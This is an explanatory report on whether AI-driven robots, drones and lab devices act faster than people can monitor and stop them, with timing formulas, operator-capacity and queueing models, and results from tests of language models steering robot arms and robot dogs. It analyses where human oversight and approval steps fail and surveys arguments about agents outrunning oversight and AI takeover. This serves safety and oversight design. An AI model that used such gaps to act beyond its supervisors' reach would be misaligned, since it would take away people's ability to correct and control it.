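# Can current AI systems act on the physical world faster than people can monitor them?

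## How an AI system's output becomes physical action

Artificial intelligence systems now operate robot arms, walking robots, drones, vehicles and laboratory instruments. Some send the machine one command at a time, while others write a program, start it and leave the machine to run it. Either way, the output has a physical effect, such as swinging an arm, opening a valve or heating a liquid. People are usually expected to watch and step in when something goes wrong, which works only if they have enough time to notice what is happening, understand it and stop it.

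To intervene in time, people need a response time shorter than the available time, which runs from the start of an action until nobody can prevent its consequence. No single speed figure settles whether they have that time, because it depends on four separate quantities: how fast the model decides, how fast the machine moves, how fast the physical consequence follows, and how many machines one person watches. A model may need ten seconds to reply, but its reply may be a program that then sends a motor hundreds of commands a second. A heater switches on at once, but the flask on top of it may take a quarter of an hour to boil over. A technician who could comfortably watch one robot arm may be unable to respond in time when watching twenty.

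### Language-model agents, robot policies and conventional automation

A language-model agent is a general-purpose language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) treats a robot as another such tool, like a calculator or web search. In this design, the model controls the robot from a distant data centre and has no special tuning for any one machine. A robot policy is a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movements. A policy that also takes camera images and written instructions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Isola notes that most robot intelligence today runs on the robot itself and suits one type of body. Conventional automation follows steps that engineers fixed in advance, such as a welding robot tracing the same seam repeatedly.

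The boundaries between these kinds of system are not sharp. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a continuum from fixed automation to goal-directed agency, and a real machine can sit at several points on it during a single task. The welding robot may correct its position very precisely, but it does not choose what to weld. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places its subject at the intersection of classical robots, many of which lack reasoning, and AI agents, many of which lack bodies. A VLA is not automatically an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that it may convert the current instruction and image into a short run of motor actions without keeping track of the larger goal or deciding when an experiment should end.

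Conventional automated machines moved faster than people could react long before language models existed. AI agents differ in how late their movements may be decided, which can leave people less time to check them. Engineers can examine a welding robot's path before the first weld, but an agent may choose its path only a moment before the arm follows it.

### One instruction, stage by stage

Suppose someone types "move the cup" to a language-model agent that has a robot arm at its disposal in another room.

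The instruction and a camera image travel to the model, which works out a next step and produces a reply. Isola attributes the long gaps between an agent's commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds, so this stage can easily take longer than all the electronics that follow. Anyone reading the reply as it appears could object before anything moves, but in an agent loop the software can pass the reply on without anyone reading it.

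A model can't move objects directly, so its reply has to include a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open format for such requests, each tool has a unique name and a schema that describes the data it works with. To move the cup, the call might name a "move object" tool and give two positions. Sending the call takes little time, but approval can take much longer if the application holds the call until someone clicks "allow". Under the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a model can find and invoke tools automatically, and there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means that something is recommended but not required. The protocol also lets application developers decide how users are involved, so a call waits for approval only if the developer built that step and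 the user left it on.

The call then reaches the equipment's own software interface, usually a driver, which translates general commands into ones the device accepts. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of a common interface of this kind, called the Model Hardware Standard. Its driver reduces device control to simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). It also generates a reference file for agents that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Translation adds little delay, and software at this stage can reject a forbidden movement before a person would have finished reading the request. This protection depends on accurate limits, and Zhu and Cai object that a common driver cannot infer them or guarantee that the descriptions users typed in are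 complete.

The controller then reads the joint sensors, compares the arm's position with its target, adjusts the motors and repeats. *Physical AI* gives time scales of minutes or hours for allocating tasks, seconds for policies and milliseconds for motor commands. Nobody can approve individual motor commands at that rate. Engineers also deliberately keep this loop independent of the language model, because a slipping cup can fall before the model finishes reasoning. People influence this stage in advance by setting speed and force limits and installing a separate protection path that can stop the motors on its own.

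The actuators then turn the signal into force. A robot arm has mass, so it takes time to reach its target and to stop. Its movement is the first stage of the process that someone can see from across the room, and a person standing beside the arm can press an emergency-stop button. A person watching a screen in another building sees the movement after a slight delay, and their stop command takes more time to reach the arm.

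The last stage is the physical outcome. A cup the robot was told to move may arrive, tip over, or never have been in the gripper. This stage can be instantaneous or take many hours, depending on the action. Software earlier in the chain may not register which outcome occurred. The Shanghai team insists on separating actions that a system has "generated", "sent", "received", "acknowledged" and "physically acted upon", because a motor command to close a door does not show that the door is shut. Someone who watches only the agent's log can see the task marked "done" when the cup has spilled.

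For a loop that runs through a remote computer, *Physical AI* adds up the delays like this:

$$D = s + e + u + c + r + k + a$$

The total delay *D* is the time taken to sense (*s*), encode the observation (*e*), send it out (*u*), compute a response (*c*), return the command (*r*), decode it (*k*) and start the actuator moving (*a*), including any time in queues. *D* must stay below a deadline set by the physical process. This deadline is very short for balance and contact, while the steps of an experiment may tolerate delays of minutes. Quoting only the model's speed can be badly misleading, because a model that computes in 5 milliseconds can still produce a useless command if its camera image sat in a queue for 100 milliseconds.

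The sum stops when the actuator begins to move, so it leaves out the movement and its effects. It also includes no time for a person to intervene. Engineers want the total to be small so that the robot can catch the slipping cup, but reducing it also leaves a person less time to veto the grasp.

### Direct control, program control and supervising a policy

How much of this chain repeats for each movement depends on how the model connects to the machine. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested language models on robots, describes the main options.

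Under direct control, the model chooses each movement and, in the most basic version, even sets the motor torques. To pick up a cup, it looks at the cup, moves the gripper a little, and looks again. Each movement requires a new reply from the model, so a robot run by a slow model pauses between movements, which gives an observer time to think. Even with these pauses, a single command can still produce a fast swing.

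Under program control, the model writes code, and the code drives the machine. The model's reply time delays only the start of the program, and after that the pace depends on the program and the hardware. The Model Hardware Standard explicitly lets an agent chain driver commands together in code files when devices have to run faster than its reasoning allows. Anthropic describes Claude nudging a laser, checking the beam through a camera and repeating this until it could write the procedure as a script, which then aligned the laser as a single command. The script removed the pauses between steps in which someone might have objected.

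A language model can also supervise a robot policy. In one setup that Berman and colleagues used, a VLA proposes an arm's next movement and the language model accepts, adjusts or replaces it, so the language model's delay again slows the control loop. In another, the language model sends a four-legged robot only a forward, sideways or turning speed, and a trained walking policy controls the legs. The language model doesn't specify individual steps, and the robot's balance doesn't depend on how quickly the model replies. Berman and colleagues also let models train a new policy from scratch and deploy it. The deployed policy then runs like any other robot policy.

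Robot policies use action chunks, which are short sequences of movements computed from one observation. Longer chunks keep the robot moving smoothly while the next computation runs, but their later movements rely on an older view of the scene. If a person reaches for the same cup as the robot partway through a chunk, the system can recompute the movements it has not begun but generally cannot take back the one under way.

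### What a physical act needs beyond access

An AI agent needs only the right password to delete a database, because the data centre already supplies the electricity and machinery. To move a cup, it needs access to a robot arm that can reach the cup, energy to drive the arm, and time for the arm and cup to travel. Often it also needs a person to put the cup where the arm can find it, repair the gripper, or set everything up again after a failure.

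Access to robots may become easy before the other steps do. Isola argues that existing robots might need no new motors, sensors or onboard processors, only a software update that exposes their controls to a model, and that any robot with an internet connection would then be a potential tool. That seems right, but a software update would not bring an out-of-reach object within a robot's range. It also would not help with older equipment that lacks a programming interface, which the Model Hardware Standard does not yet cover.

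The need for people is harder to remove. At the biotechnology company Genentech, according to Anthropic, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that errors from foaming protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs, and could only be corrected physically. Even a "lights-out" factory, where no one is regularly stationed on the floor, needs people for exceptions, supervision and maintenance. An agent might hire people for physical tasks. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where software agents can search for people, post paid tasks and release the payment. Hiring people lets an agent do things its own equipment can't, but only at human speed.

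All of this tends to slow AI systems down, which helps the people monitoring them, but physical actions are often irreversible, which works against them. A software team can often recover from an error by restoring a saved copy, but that doesn't undo a chemical spill, a contaminated sample or a broken part. Lost messages can also do damage. If a dispenser delivers a dose but its confirmation never arrives, an agent that repeats the command delivers the dose twice. Perlo and colleagues distinguish embodied AI from purely virtual AI by how directly it can cause harm. Both can cause harm, but a machine with a body can hit or cut somebody without any intermediary. The distinction is not sharp, because a digital command can have physical effects through whatever system receives it.

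Noticing a mistake late also matters more when the mistake can't be undone. If a robot arm puts a cup on the wrong shelf, a supervisor who notices a minute later has lost only a minute, but if the arm knocks the cup onto a stone floor and breaks it, noticing a minute later helps little.

### Seeing, understanding and stopping

People use "monitor" for three abilities that need not go together: seeing an action, understanding it, and being able to stop it.

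A person can see an action as it happens, through a camera, a log or a direct view, without understanding whether it is the right one. That judgment depends on context. For example, resistance is normal while a robot tightens a screw cap, but the same resistance before the threads engage may signal a fault. An experienced technician watching the arm may recognize the problem when a visitor who sees the same thing does not.

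To stop a machine safely, a stop signal must be able to reach it, and the machine must have a safe state to move into. Cancelling a task in software is not an emergency stop. In ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, the system may accept a cancellation while the mechanism still needs time to slow down or secure its load. The safe way to stop also depends on the part that is moving or holding a load. A moving base can brake, but a gripper holding an object may have to keep gripping, and a joint supporting a weight may need controlled braking because cutting its power would let the weight fall.

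The timing of human review matters just as much. If a person must approve an action first, nothing moves until they agree, so the machine's speed hardly matters. But this safeguard depends on what the person sees. Zhu and Cai observe that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong number in a later command. Someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. People also get used to clicking "allow", and confirming every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Program control makes approval harder, because the person must judge what the code will do once it runs.

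Live supervision means watching a machine while it acts, with the power to intervene. People supervising this way need to see what the machine is doing, understand it and stop it in the time available.

People who review an action afterwards work from logs, recordings and the state of the room. They are too late to prevent damage such as a broken cup, but they can stop the same program from running again, which may be enough if the action is reversible. For an irreversible action, consulting a person only afterwards is what Zhu and Cai call "notification rather than control".

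## The timing argument and its calculations

Live supervision works only if everything a person has to do to stop a machine fits into the available time. Written as a condition:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

Both sides of the comparison start when the action starts. Noticing, understanding and deciding depend on the person. Transmitting the stop signal takes almost no time from a button wired to the motors, but the delay can matter over a mobile network. Stopping lasts until the machine is in a safe state, so it includes braking, setting down a load or closing a valve. The times add up because each step normally has to wait for the one before it. A faster emergency stop therefore helps little if the person needs half a minute to understand what is happening.

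Having the authority to intervene doesn't change this calculation. As *Physical AI* puts it, an override that can't bring the system into a safe state in time "offers little practical control". According to a separate 2026 survey, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges*, a robot needs a safe way to wait if handing control to a person takes longer than the remaining safety margin. Standing still may not be safe, because a legged robot that freezes mid-stride can fall over.

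### Distance, speed and response time

For a moving machine, the condition becomes a question of distance. The machine keeps travelling at speed *v* until the stop signal takes effect, after a response time *t*, and then brakes with deceleration *a*. It comes to rest after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *vt* is the distance it travels before the brakes act and *v*²/2*a* is the braking distance. Standards for industrial robots use similar arithmetic to set how far people must stay from a moving arm.

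The three cases below use round numbers for illustration, not measurements. They assume that an alert bystander who is already watching gets a stop signal to the machine in 2 seconds, and that a remote operator who must first understand the scene takes 20 seconds. They also assume that the robot dog brakes at 2 m/s² and the arm at 5 m/s². Measured response times vary widely with the task and where people are looking.

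| Case | Time until the harm | Alert bystander (2 s) | Remote operator (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog at 1 m/s, obstacle 5 m ahead | 5 s | Stops after 2.25 m, in time | Would need 20.25 m, too late |
| Robot arm at 1 m/s, 0.3 m to go | 0.3 s | Would need 2.1 m, too late | Would need 20.1 m, too late |
| Tank that overflows in 20 minutes | 1,200 s | In time | In time |

The dog and the arm move at the same speed, but the bystander can stop only one of them in time because they have different amounts of room left. Better brakes would hardly help in these cases, because the machines cover nearly all the distance during the response time. Braking matters more at higher speeds, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 m/s, the dog covers 4 m before the bystander's signal takes effect and another 1 m while braking, which uses up the whole 5 m.

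The tank is easy to handle if someone is watching it, since twenty seconds is less than 2% of the time available. But an operator who checks it every half hour could look just before it starts to fill and not look again until ten minutes after it has overflowed. For slow processes, nearly all the risk comes from how long people take to notice a problem, rather than how quickly they react once they do.

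### Slow replies and fast movement

A machine's speed is different from the speed of the model that controls it, though people can easily confuse the two. Suppose a language model takes 30 seconds to write a program for an arm, and the arm then moves at 1 m/s for 10 seconds. The arm's average speed over the full 40 seconds is only 0.25 m/s, but it would hit an obstacle 0.3 m along its path 0.3 seconds after it starts moving.

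The 30 seconds also don't serve as a warning. The program is unfinished for most of that time, so nobody can check it, and if the software runs the code as soon as it arrives, no one has previewed any of the 10 seconds of motion. Someone watching the arm sees it do nothing for half a minute and then move. The delay may make the movement more dangerous. Unless the code reads the sensors again, it relies on a camera image that is 30 seconds old when the arm starts and 40 seconds old when it finishes, and a person could have walked up to the bench by then.

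Under direct control, the pauses between replies help a bystander only if each reply produces a small movement, such as 2 cm. A figure such as "30 seconds per reply" is of little use without knowing how far and how fast the machine then moves.

### How many machines one person can manage

Robots work without trouble much of the time, so one person can often look after several. Researchers call the number a person can manage the fan-out. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates it from two averages. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person must then work with it to restore peak performance.

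$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot can run unattended for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can serve three others in the meantime, and so can manage four robots. A stricter performance threshold shortens the neglect time, so one person can manage fewer robots. The formula assumes that the robots are identical and work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can be left long enough for the person to attend to all the others.

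Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* proposed an older version, which uses the ratio of the time a robot stays active to the time each interaction takes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets through a mixed-reality display, used this kind of ratio to choose its fleet sizes. In pilot trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of those interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. The others took about 38 seconds for flying a drone manually and 51 for replanning its route. Those figures imply roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot, depending on the mix of the longer tasks.

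Such estimates are probably too high. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that the basic formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. They add this wait time (*WT*) to the bottom of the fraction:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

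Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising four military drones and found that waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the loss came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated system, where people stepped in only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. They present their corrected figure as an upper limit too, not as a forecast of what a person can handle. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, also finds the older models overly optimistic, partly because neglect time doesn't separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves.

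The formula is sometimes too pessimistic. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that if an operator can send one command to many robots, the interaction time per robot shrinks and the fan-out rises. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's simulated search task showed diminishing returns after about eight robots, but some swarm tasks have no such plateau. Sending one command to many robots helps with giving orders but is less obviously useful for catching mistakes, since one bad command reaches every robot at once.

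A more basic problem with using fan-out as a measure of safety is that neglect time describes how long a robot usually works acceptably on its own, not how long people have to respond once something goes wrong. A robot dog might need help only once an hour but need it within 5 seconds.

### When calls for help form a queue

Averages also don't show what happens when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimated how busy one operator would be with ten robots by multiplying the number of robots by the help time and dividing by the running time. By this estimate, the operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The study extrapolated these averages from a single robot and warns that they don't cap how many alerts can occur at once or how long waits can be.

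A larger hypothetical fleet has 100 robots, each of which calls for help once an hour on average, and each call takes 3 minutes. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy five operators. Five would still be too few, because calls arrive irregularly and operators who are busy every minute can never clear a backlog.

The standard model for this situation assumes that calls arrive at random and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. For a workload of *a* operators and a staff of *c*, the probability that a caller has to wait is

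$$P = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the mean wait is *P* times the average handling time, divided by *c* − *a*. With *a* = 5 and six operators, *P* is 0.588, so the mean wait is 0.588 × 3 ÷ 1, or about 1.8 minutes. With eight operators, *P* is 0.167, and the mean wait is 0.167 × 3 ÷ 3 minutes, or about 10 seconds.

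| Operators | Share of time busy | Calls that have to wait | Mean wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 1.8 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 42% | 0.6% | Under 1 second |

Increasing the number of operators from six to eight makes a big difference. It also means they would be busy less than 70% of the time, a limit that Cummings and Mitchell take from earlier studies in which operators above it performed significantly worse. Six operators would be well over the limit and seven slightly over it. The basic fan-out formula, with 60 minutes of neglect time and 3 of interaction time, would give each operator 21 robots, while eight operators would have 12.5 each.

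Even the 10-second average is a little misleading, because eight operators would answer five in six calls immediately and the rest would wait a minute on average. A delivery robot that has pulled over to the kerb can wait a minute, but a machine about to hit something can't. Even an immediate answer would be too late for that machine if the operator then needed 20 seconds to understand the scene. Answering more than 99% of calls immediately would take twelve operators, over twice as many as the workload alone requires.

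The model also assumes that any operator can take any call, that operators answer calls in order of arrival, and that they don't get tired. It slightly overstates waiting times because it treats the supply of calls as endless, when a robot already waiting for help can't make another call. Finally, it assumes that each robot detects its own trouble and calls for help, so it leaves out robots that don't detect that they are about to do damage.

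The assumption that robots call for help independently is the most likely to fail badly. A network fault, a sudden change in the weather or a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet at once, especially if every machine runs the same model. If all 100 robots called at the same time, eight operators would take more than half an hour to reach the last one. Waits can also depend on how operators give instructions. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote control of automated vehicles at road works, requests went unattended for longer as their number grew. At every level of demand, the delay was shortest when people planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory. Actual staffing ratios differ between services, so the example illustrates how waits change but doesn't estimate how many people a real fleet needs.

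### Claims that agents outrun oversight

Several authors in law and AI governance argue that the condition already fails, or soon will, for AI agents in general. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is difficult to ensure effective oversight when agents operate at "superhuman speed and scale", including when they interact with each other. Their discussion of oversight gives no timings. In their opening example, a Claude model ran an office vending machine at a loss for a month, and stopping it didn't require a quick reaction. The claim may still be right, but it covers software as well as machines, and for machines the timing has to be calculated for each case.

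They also argue that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, and that a rollback requires a safe state to return to. The objection to kill switches seems weaker to me for physical machines than for software, because an engineer can limit force or distance without predicting the agent's plan.

 The objection to rollbacks is stronger, since a robot can't unspill a chemical.

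The European Union's AI Act also relies on people being able to stop a system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to let people halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure, but it sets no time limit. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting it is technically feasible. They add that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige the organisations using the systems to implement them. The high-risk obligations begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

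Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, go further and write that direct supervision is impossible because autonomous systems operate faster than people can react and make decisions that people struggle to understand. This is too strong as a general statement. It holds for the arm with 0.3 m to go but not for the tank. Their own account of meaningful human control, which requires informed choices "within adequate timeframes", allows for that difference.

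*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method that treats accidents as failures of control, explains that when feedback arrives too fast for a controller to react to, the controller has to act on predictions instead. It adds that people may predict a fast, complex AI system poorly. If the arm moved too fast for a bystander to react, they could stop it only by pressing the button before it had done anything visibly wrong. They would have to guess which movements would end badly, and would either stop many harmless ones or miss the harmful one.

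Part of this literature concerns systems that don't exist yet. In "Control Inversion", Anthony Aguirre argues that a race to superintelligence would put people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves (reported in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). Speed is only one part of that argument, and showing that a robot arm is quicker than a technician wouldn't establish his conclusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), whose definition of agents includes robots, drones and vehicles, addresses the delay in courts, which settle who is responsible slowly and after the event. It proposes software that checks an agent's legal authority at the time of each act. Such a check could refuse an unauthorised command, but it wouldn't help anyone catch a permitted movement that was going wrong.

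Isola's argument that any connected robot could become a model's tool mainly concerns the number of machines. Giving a robot AI now takes substantial engineering effort, which limits how quickly such robots spread. He argues that AI control could spread through existing machines much faster without that step. This would not add supervisors, so the same eight people could end up watching a thousand robots instead of a hundred. Isola expects users to permit such control, but notes that the connection could also be vulnerable to hacking.

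He notes that, besides the delays between commands, current models may be less reliable than established robotic systems and perform far worse than dedicated ones. He suspects these limitations can be overcome. Faster models would also remove whatever protection the delays now give.

### Slowing the machine to a human pace

However, people don't have to let the machine run at full speed. Requiring approval before each action makes the machine wait, and a speed limit gives people more time. The condition is partly a design choice, and people can often meet it by changing the machine rather than themselves.

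The stopping-distance formula also gives the maximum speed at which a person could stop each robot within a set distance. The remote operator, who takes 20 seconds to respond, could stop the robot dog within 5 m only if it walked at about 0.25 m/s, which would make every journey take four times as long. The bystander could stop the arm within 0.3 m only if it moved at about 0.15 m/s, almost seven times slower than before. For the remote operator to stop the arm within the same 0.3 m, it would have to move at 1.5 cm/s, and few people would buy an arm to use at that speed.

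Approval takes a reviewer's attention as well as time. If a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each program before it runs, the model that computes for 30 seconds and then moves the arm for 10 has a cycle of 60 seconds instead of 40, so the arm does a third less work. The reviewer is busy for 20 seconds of every minute, so 100 such arms would need more than 33 people reviewing without a break. The robots in the earlier example, which needed people only for exceptions, required the work of five operators. Approving a program once and running it many times would take much less reviewing, but nobody would check whether the scene had changed since the approval.

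A less demanding approach is to restrict what the machine may do and save human judgement for the actions that matter most. Liu and Xu suggest full autonomy for routine, low-risk work, supervision for moderate risks and a human decision for high ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, similarly argues that people can keep effective control without approving every action by hand, and that bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can reduce supervisors' workload. The value of these measures depends on whether they still constrain the system when conditions change. Someone also has to sort the actions by risk beforehand, and the same movement of a robot arm may be harmless with an empty cup but not with a full one.

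A speed limit on the arm doesn't slow some events, such as the fall of a cup that has already slipped from the gripper. From a height of 1 m, the cup reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds, so a person who takes 2 seconds to respond could have prevented the fall only by rejecting the grasp.

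## Tests of AI models that steer robots movement by movement

When a model controls a robot directly, its reply time limits how often the robot can change what it is doing. In July 2026, language models were far too slow to control any robot that has to keep its balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times faster to reach that rate.

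Those figures come from tests that Anthropic ran on twelve models from five companies. Half were Claude models, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. The others were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, two of Google's Gemini models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6+. In simulation, the models controlled three simple devices (a pendulum, a hopping robot and a set of pinball flippers), a Unitree Go2 robot dog with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with 7. A few runs used a real Go2. Depending on the test, a model chose each movement itself, wrote a control program, trained a new policy, or steered an existing one. Most combinations of model and test had 35 trials. The main arm tests had 200, five for each of 40 kitchen tasks from the standard LIBERO benchmark, and the robot dog's navigation tests had 100.

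The logs also show roughly how long each turn took. A text-only turn without reasoning usually lasted 2 to 8 seconds, and one or two camera images raised that to 5 to 15. With high reasoning, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and occasionally up to three minutes. Berman and colleagues did not run a formal latency study, and delays varied with the provider and server load, so the numbers are precise enough to distinguish seconds from milliseconds but not much finer differences. Despite the extra time, reasoning had hardly any effect on most of the results.

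### Results from a paused simulator

When a model controlled the legged robots' joints directly, Berman and colleagues froze the simulator after each command and restarted it when the next one arrived. This let them test whether a model would choose the right movements if it were fast enough. Without the pause, every model would have failed just for being slow. A robot dog's body, falling from a height of 30 cm, hits the floor in about a quarter of a second, and the first correction would have come at least two seconds later.

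Some models partly succeeded. Opus 4.6 kept the simulated dog balanced but couldn't get it to stand up from the floor. No model got the humanoid up from the floor, whichever control method it used. The direct-control results are an upper limit on what these models could do with faster replies. They are very weak evidence of how well the models could control a real legged robot today, because a real robot, unlike the simulated one, keeps falling while the model thinks.

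Delays matter much less for an arm on a fixed base, because it stays where it is until the next command. According to the study's appendix, the simulator was therefore left running during the arm tests. But the main text mentions a "paused simulator upper bound" in connection with the arm, so it isn't entirely clear whether the simulator was paused. Either way, the arm results are closer to what a real arm would do now, at least in scenes like these, where nothing else moves.

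Under direct control, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the arm tasks. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing. Mythos Preview's success rate on a ten-task subset rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image and ask what was at that point and how far away it was.

Letting the models accept or change proposals from MolmoAct, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, helped much more. Every model did far better than it had alone but worse than MolmoAct alone, which scored 86% according to the website Understanding Robots. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's score than some older Claude models did because it overruled good proposals too often. Supervision improved on MolmoAct's results only on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Mythos Preview solved a substantial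 share of these, though each model had only 36 trials.

### Two robot dogs that people had to stop

The runs with a real Go2 give a first, anecdotal look at live supervision. In one, Opus 4.6 was steering the robot dog around an office using a camera view with a crosshair drawn on it. The model stated that a small bin ahead was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair, but the bin was directly in front of the dog. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres before people stopped the dog.

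In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table marked with a large blue X. The dog was facing a glass door that reflected the table, and the model sent the dog charging towards the reflection. This time people stopped the dog before it damaged the door or itself.

The people watching were researchers testing an unreliable system, so they were paying about as much attention as any supervisor would, but they stopped the first dog only after it had hit something. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have learned its plan before the collision, but would also have had to look at the bin to see that the reasoning was wrong.

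The model's slow replies may not have helped the supervisors much. A walking policy moves the robot dog's legs. If it keeps following the last speed command until a new one arrives, a dog walking at 0.5 m/s covers 2.5 to 7.5 m in the 5 to 15 seconds that a reply with images takes, which is further than the bin travelled. Berman and colleagues don't report the dogs' actual speed, how long people took to react, or how many runs had no trouble, so we can't estimate from the two incidents how often supervisors step in too late.

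### GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, direct control of robot arms had improved a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra receives three camera images and gives a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary planning software then plans a path and moves the arms along it, sending commands at 25 Hz. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same planning software, so the software alone can't explain Astra's result.

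Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of its attempts, against under 5% for the best robot policy. It built a tower in only 2% of its attempts, against 79% for the best policy. In one recorded failure, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block, and in another it missed an object moving past on a conveyor. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, another model might have come first if the test had included a couple more tasks of the kind Astra is bad at.

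RoboDojo also doesn't penalize slow models. Each trial allows a fixed number of model calls and a fixed number of movement steps, but thinking time counts towards neither, so a model would get the same score even if it took an hour over each reply.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robot arms because Astra repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. The damage matters more for human monitoring than the benchmark score does, because it happened even though people were presumably standing by and the model had to reason between movements.

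A smaller trial on a real robot went much better. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests at Toloka, an AI data company, that each used a two-armed robot and 20 fixed scenes. In the harder test, the robot had to pick up a named object from a set of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of the scenes when it steered the arms directly, compared with 30% for a classical system that detected the object, built a 3D model of the scene and planned a path. Astra had also written the classical system's code, so the test compared two ways of using the same model.

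Toloka's result comes from a small trial the company ran itself. A 90% success rate over 20 scenes is 18 successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The equivalent range for the classical system is roughly 15% to 52%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, but it may not carry over to other objects or laboratories. Toropov also notes that the direct approach needed adjustments for latency and cost about $5 an episode. Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robot models, saw a similarly large jump on a simpler task. Understanding Robots reports that Astra placed a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5.

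### How long the pauses last

Astra is more competent than its predecessors, but it still pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. This is far too slow for most robot tasks, according to Understanding Robots. The most precise figure comes from an Nvidia simulation, in which each reply took 18.56 seconds on average when Astra steered the robot directly, according to unwire.hk's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). That is longer than the 5 to 15 seconds in Anthropic's logs for turns with images and no reasoning, though the two tests used different models and set-ups.

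These delays add up over a task. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl that had a sheet of paper over it, while a specialized robot model took seven seconds. Published tests often leave such times out. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of each Astra episode but not its duration, because the researchers were measuring what the system could do and could shorten the testing by running episodes in parallel. Omitting duration is reasonable when comparing designs, but a supervisor can't tell from the results how long the robot stands still.

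The length of the pauses also depends on the software around the model. Without changing the model, Robocurve gave Astra tools to change the speed of its movements and to send several commands without waiting for a new reply after each. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the median time to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and that successes rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10. The average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13. A supervisor who relied on the pauses would have lost most of them through an update that the robot's owner had good reason to install.

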